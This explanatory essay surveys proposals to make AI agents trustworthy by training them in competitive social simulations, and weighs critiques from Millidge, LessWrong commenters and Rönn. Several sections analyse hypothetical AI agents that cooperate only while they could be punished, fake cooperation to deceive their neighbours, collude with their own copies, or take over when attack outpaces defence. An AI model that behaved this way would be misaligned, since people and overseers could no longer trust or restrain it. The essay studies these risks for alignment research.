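Pressing red guarantees survival, so a player who cares only about surviving has no reason to press blue. Nobody dies if everyone presses red, but agreeing on blue tolerates mistakes better. In a group of 100 that has agreed on red, each person who presses blue by mistake dies, while a group that has agreed on blue can absorb 49 mistakes without a death. The worst result is an even split, in which the 50 people who pressed blue die. The right button therefore depends on what the others will do, which the payoffs alone don't determine.

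Agarwal reports that language models often chose blue when they answered quickly, and chose red more often when they reasoned explicitly or had trained heavily on formal problems. Agarwal gives no counts and treats the pattern as suggestive, since small changes in wording can change a model's answer. Other experiments on reasoning models, such as *CoopEval*, gave mixed results.

Agarwal proposes "Reinforcement Learning from Social Evolution" as a remedy. Language models became much better at programming when training rewarded them for code that ran correctly, and Agarwal expects a similar gain from worlds in which bargaining, reputation and broken trust have consequences. The comparison is imperfect because tests check whether code works, whereas in a social world other agents judge behavior, and an agent can earn reward by misleading them. Agarwal acknowledges that in a world of many AI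 agents, an arms race could make them better at defecting and hiding their motives. The essay presents no training results.

A more recent essay is "Origins of Trust" by David Bloomin and Shear (October 2026). According to the summary in Softmax's *Essays and research*, it starts from the premise that every plan for alignment ends with AI systems that people trust, and that there are two theories of where that trust comes from.

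### When cooperation stops paying

An AI system that learned to cooperate because cooperation benefited it may stop when the benefit ends. A commenter on *Half-baked alignment idea* raised this concern first, saying an AI might notice it does well in the real world without cooperating with people.

Suppose an agent gains 2 points by robbing a weaker agent but loses 20 if a stronger agent later hears of the robbery and punishes it. Restraint is the better choice if the chance of punishment is above 10%, and in the training world punishment is close to certain. An AI system that believed itself the most capable agent anywhere might put the chance at 1%, which would make robbery the better choice. An agent that had learned never to rob the weak and one that had learned to estimate its chance of punishment would both behave perfectly in training and earn the same reward. The reward therefore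 can't favour the agent that would still refrain from robbery when punishment was unlikely.

The first reply is that the conscience stays fixed, so it can't learn from the new conditions. But a fixed policy can still act differently in a new situation. If the conscience learned to cooperate only when someone could punish it, freezing it won't remove that condition. The second reply is that cooperation should also be the more useful strategy in the real world. If so, much of the protection comes from real-world institutions, and someone has to keep them strong enough.

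The planner experiment by Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor is the closest existing evidence on whether cooperation lasts once the planner's incentives are removed. When they turned these off, cooperation collapsed in the Prisoner's Dilemma but persisted in the Stag Hunt. Their agents had only two actions and kept learning after the change, unlike agents whose values are fixed after training. A designer could run a similar test in a richer world by removing the stronger agents after training and recording how the remaining agents treat weaker ones.

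### Which values competition produces

The objection assumes that agents calculate whether cooperating is worthwhile. People often keep promises without doing so, and some researchers think AI systems could come to do the same. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, a talk from December 2025, Millidge argues that competition produced human kindness and fairness. A group whose members help one another beats individuals who fight, and anger helps the group by leading people to punish members who cheat. Rules such as "thou shalt not steal" sum up long experience of what sustains cooperation, for people who can't work out each case from scratch.

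Millidge expects competition to have this effect only under certain conditions, which a world full of AI systems might not meet.

| Condition | Why it matters | What could change with AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Coalitions can restrain any one member | One system might outgrow all the others |
| Gains from working together | If goals are completely opposed, there is nothing to trade | Systems that each pursue a single goal would have less to offer one another |
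| A need to prevent cheating | Many values exist to discourage it | If systems could read one another's internal states, cheating might become impossible and those values unnecessary |
| Memory and reputation | Agents that will meet again have reason to behave | Longer lives and better memories would strengthen this |
| Good communication | Agents have to reach agreements | Direct exchange of internal states would make this easier |
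| Limited computation | Agents fall back on general rules | Systems might calculate every time whether defecting pays |

Better memory and communication would make cooperation among AI systems easier than it is among people. More computing power, however, would make lasting values less likely. A system with enough computing power would need no rule against stealing, because it could find the particular cases in which stealing would benefit it.

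One commenter on the talk argued that even ordinary agents drop rules that stop being useful, just as someone who has used one kind of appointment calendar for years will switch to a better one. An agent that learned cooperation as a useful habit could drop it in the same way, unlike a person who values friendship for its own sake. The commenter thinks evolution gave people motives like this, but that an AI system that learns during its life that cooperation is useful would value it only for its usefulness.

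In reply, Millidge agreed that competition doesn't always produce good values, and that cooperation among AI systems needn't include people. The remaining disagreement is whether training is more like evolution, which builds lasting motives, or more like a person acquiring a habit. None of the experiments with evolved foragers tested whether their good behavior lasts longer than that of agents trained by reinforcement learning.

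### Agents that only look cooperative

An agent that depends on the goodwill of others has to convince them that it cooperates, which can be easier than cooperating. Commenters on *Half-baked alignment idea* predicted an arms race in which some agents find new ways to deceive and others learn to detect the deception. The Claude town in Emergence World had no recorded crimes but the most false pleas for money, which shows that agents can keep a clean record and still mislead their neighbours.

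The post's author answered that altruism is computationally hard to fake, because an agent faking it has to track what each neighbour has seen, which a truly altruistic agent doesn't need to do. On this view, agents will evolve some real altruism, particularly where cooperation brings large rewards and resources are plentiful, and will police agents that lack it.

Policing is unlikely to eliminate cheats, however. Suppose an agent loses 1 point by checking a neighbour and saves 25 by catching a cheat. Checking is then worthwhile only while more than 4% of neighbours cheat. If cheating becomes rarer, agents stop checking and cheats return, just as agents in Commons Harvest would stop guarding a patch once attackers became rare. A human society can live with a few cheats, but the training would have to produce an AI system that people can trust with a great deal of power. A population in which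 one in 25 members deceives others successfully is a poor source of such systems.

If agents vote on who deserves resources, a clever agent could also cheat by building a swarm of simple agents that always vote for it. The author conceded this, and another participant suggested that only people should vote, with AI systems holding whatever authority people grant them. That would remove the swarm's advantage, but it would rely on human control for something the cooperative world was supposed to achieve.

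Agents that punish defection also punish people they have misunderstood. A commenter gave the example of an AI that takes a friendly pat on the back for an assault. Between two strict tit-for-tat players, one such mistake starts a chain of retaliation that ends only with another mistake. If each player forgives a defection with probability q, the chain lasts for

(1 − q)/q

retaliations on average, which is nine when q is 10% and two when it is a third. Forgiving more often makes exploitation easier. When one side is far more powerful, even a single mistaken retaliation may be too many, which is why the commenter would prefer an AI that doesn't harm people whatever it believes about them.

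### Partners who can't repay

Tit-for-tat gives an agent a reason to treat others well only if they can respond. Under Wolfe and Plotkin's condition, an agent benefits from cooperating only if its partner's reciprocity exceeds the ratio of cost to benefit. A partner that can neither repay nor retaliate has a reciprocity of zero, so the agent never benefits from cooperating with it, however much the partner would gain. People might be in that position with a far more capable AI system. A commenter on Millidge's talk observed that humans' treatment of other animals is not encouraging.

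The LessWrong proposal relies on other agents to punish a strong agent when its victim is too weak to do so. The victim's friends might unite against the strong agent, or a smarter agent might arrive and take the victim's side. This works only if these other agents learn what happened and care about it. Uniting also has a free-rider problem, because each weak agent would rather let the others take the risk.

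Millidge distinguishes between an agent that is more powerful than any other individual and one that is more powerful than all the others combined. Coalitions can restrain the first kind. To keep AI systems in that position, a participant in the LessWrong discussion proposes giving them all about the same power, or limiting the smartest ones to monitoring the others, raising the alarm and switching off any that misbehave. This conflicts with the author's wish for a wide mix of abilities, which is meant to teach strong agents to respect weak ones.

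Another remedy is to include beings in the training world that can never repay anyone. Learning agents will ignore or exploit these beings unless doing so loses reward, so the proposal divides agents into "copyable" ones, which come back after death, and "non-copyable" ones, which stand for people. Whenever a non-copyable agent is harmed or dies, every agent loses points.

Suppose ten copyable agents share a world in which a killing earns the killer 5 points, but every agent, including the killer, then loses 3. The killer still gains 2 points overall, but the other nine lose 27 between them and so have a reason to stop it. If the penalty is 6 points each, the killer also loses overall, and no policing is needed. In both cases the agents protect the weak because the designer wrote a penalty for harming them. The designer therefore still has to specify what counts as harm, and to whom, which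 is the difficulty the proposal was meant to avoid.

### If attacking is easier than defending

A group can restrain a defector only if it can defend itself. Suppose one strong agent faces 20 weak ones, and 12 of them must gather to overpower it. Gathering takes five steps. If the strong agent can disable one opponent per step, 15 are left and the coalition wins. If it can disable two per step, only ten are left and the strong agent can defeat them all, even though the weak agents are just as willing to cooperate. In the Kempner team's Ocean world, gathering to defend would have been dangerous, because one attack killed everything in a block of nine squares.

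A critic of Softmax asked Shear whether a stable cooperative group depends on attackers not having too great an advantage. Shear replied that large-scale cooperation needs cells that generally try to stay aligned and are good at it, and an immune system that steps in when some of them fail. He compared failures of organic alignment to cancer and failures of hierarchical alignment to coups. In his view, an AI that tries to take over everything has already become cancerous.

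The critic answered that if attackers have too strong an advantage, the immune system gives a false sense of security. Shear's reply reduces the problem, because fewer defectors are easier to defend against, but the group still depends on its defences. If each of 1,000 agents has an independent 0.1% chance per year of turning on the rest, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 63%. Where a single defector can win, the group needs either near-perfect agents or strong defences. A designer can set the strength of weapons in a simulation, but in the real world the balance between attack and defence depends on technology.

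AI systems' ability to copy themselves adds to the difficulty. Millidge points out that human empires stop growing partly because rulers have to rely on generals and officials who may serve themselves. An AI system could send copies of itself instead, which would remove much of that limit and let one agent form a coalition with its own copies.

### From simulated neighbours to people

Agents that have learned to treat each other well might not treat people the same way. The LessWrong post describes this as a key danger, because people differ from the agents in the simulation and many people are likely to be hostile to AI. Evolved ravens spared only agents with markers similar to their own, and the winners of the Melting Pot contest used a signal to recognise their own side before hunting strangers.

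A commenter asked how an AI would tell an agent from a rock, and whether an ant would count. The author proposed counting anything that responds to incentives, can communicate its intentions, and can help or harm the AI. People meet these conditions now, but they would fail the last one if an AI became so capable that nothing they did could help or harm it.

One proposal to discourage prejudice is to give agents random visible traits that have no connection to how they behave. An agent that judged others by their looks would make worse choices than one that judged them by their actions. This should teach agents to ignore the particular traits that varied in training. But being human would be a new trait, linked to real differences in speed, knowledge and usefulness, so even an agent that discriminates only on relevant grounds might treat people badly.

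Softmax plans to add human participants to its tests, which would allow a direct comparison of how agents treat people and other programs. Millidge suggests bringing people into AI society through brain-computer interfaces, so that they can communicate about as fast as AI systems do. Another of Millidge's suggestions is to give as many AI systems as possible values that overlap with human ones, so that they could join forces against the systems that lack them. This plan relies on some other method having already aligned most AI systems.

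### Is life on Earth good evidence?

Softmax and Millidge both draw confidence from the history of life, in which cells, animals and people repeatedly learned to cooperate. In *The Fragility of Life Hypothesis and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Rönn questions whether that history is typical. He hypothesizes that natural selection tends to produce traits that help their bearers for a while and eventually destroy everything. Observers exist only where this hasn't happened, so they would see a record of survival even if survival were rare.

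Rönn imagines 10 billion sealed rooms, each with its own ecosystem. In each generation there is a one-in-six risk of a "kamikaze gene", which makes its bearers consume so much that everything in the room eventually dies. If a sixth of the surviving rooms fail each time, the number left after 126 generations is

10,000,000,000 × (5/6)¹²⁶ ≈ 1.

The inhabitants of the last room can look back on more than a hundred generations of stability and conclude that life is robust, but they cannot see the other rooms.

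Rönn also gives evidence from Earth. Starving *Myxococcus xanthus* bacteria gather in colonies to share resources, and freeloaders that evolve inside a colony can drive it extinct. About 2.4 billion years ago, cyanobacteria began to release oxygen, which poisoned many organisms. These cases show that evolution can favour self-destructive behaviour. They are weaker evidence that such behaviour could end all life, since life recovered each time, although any observer would find such recoveries if the hypothesis were true.

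When a reader asked for the best argument against the hypothesis, Rönn answered that diverse life may be very hard to wipe out. A trait that ruins one species leaves others that live differently. As long as some survive, the standard equations for competing populations suggest that their numbers will stabilize again after the catastrophe. He thinks detailed evolutionary simulations and the search for life elsewhere in the solar system are the most reliable way to find out, because researchers can count the worlds where life died out.

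Some evolved ecologies already allow a rough count of extinctions. In the Kempner team's beach world, populations died out far more often on small maps than on large ones. This fits the idea that size protects life, although the team varied area, not diversity. Borkowski's results are less reassuring, because life continued after immune plants appeared but its diversity did not last. Anyone training AI systems in such worlds would face the same survivorship bias on a smaller scale if they discarded the runs that ended in extinction and studied only the surviving agents.
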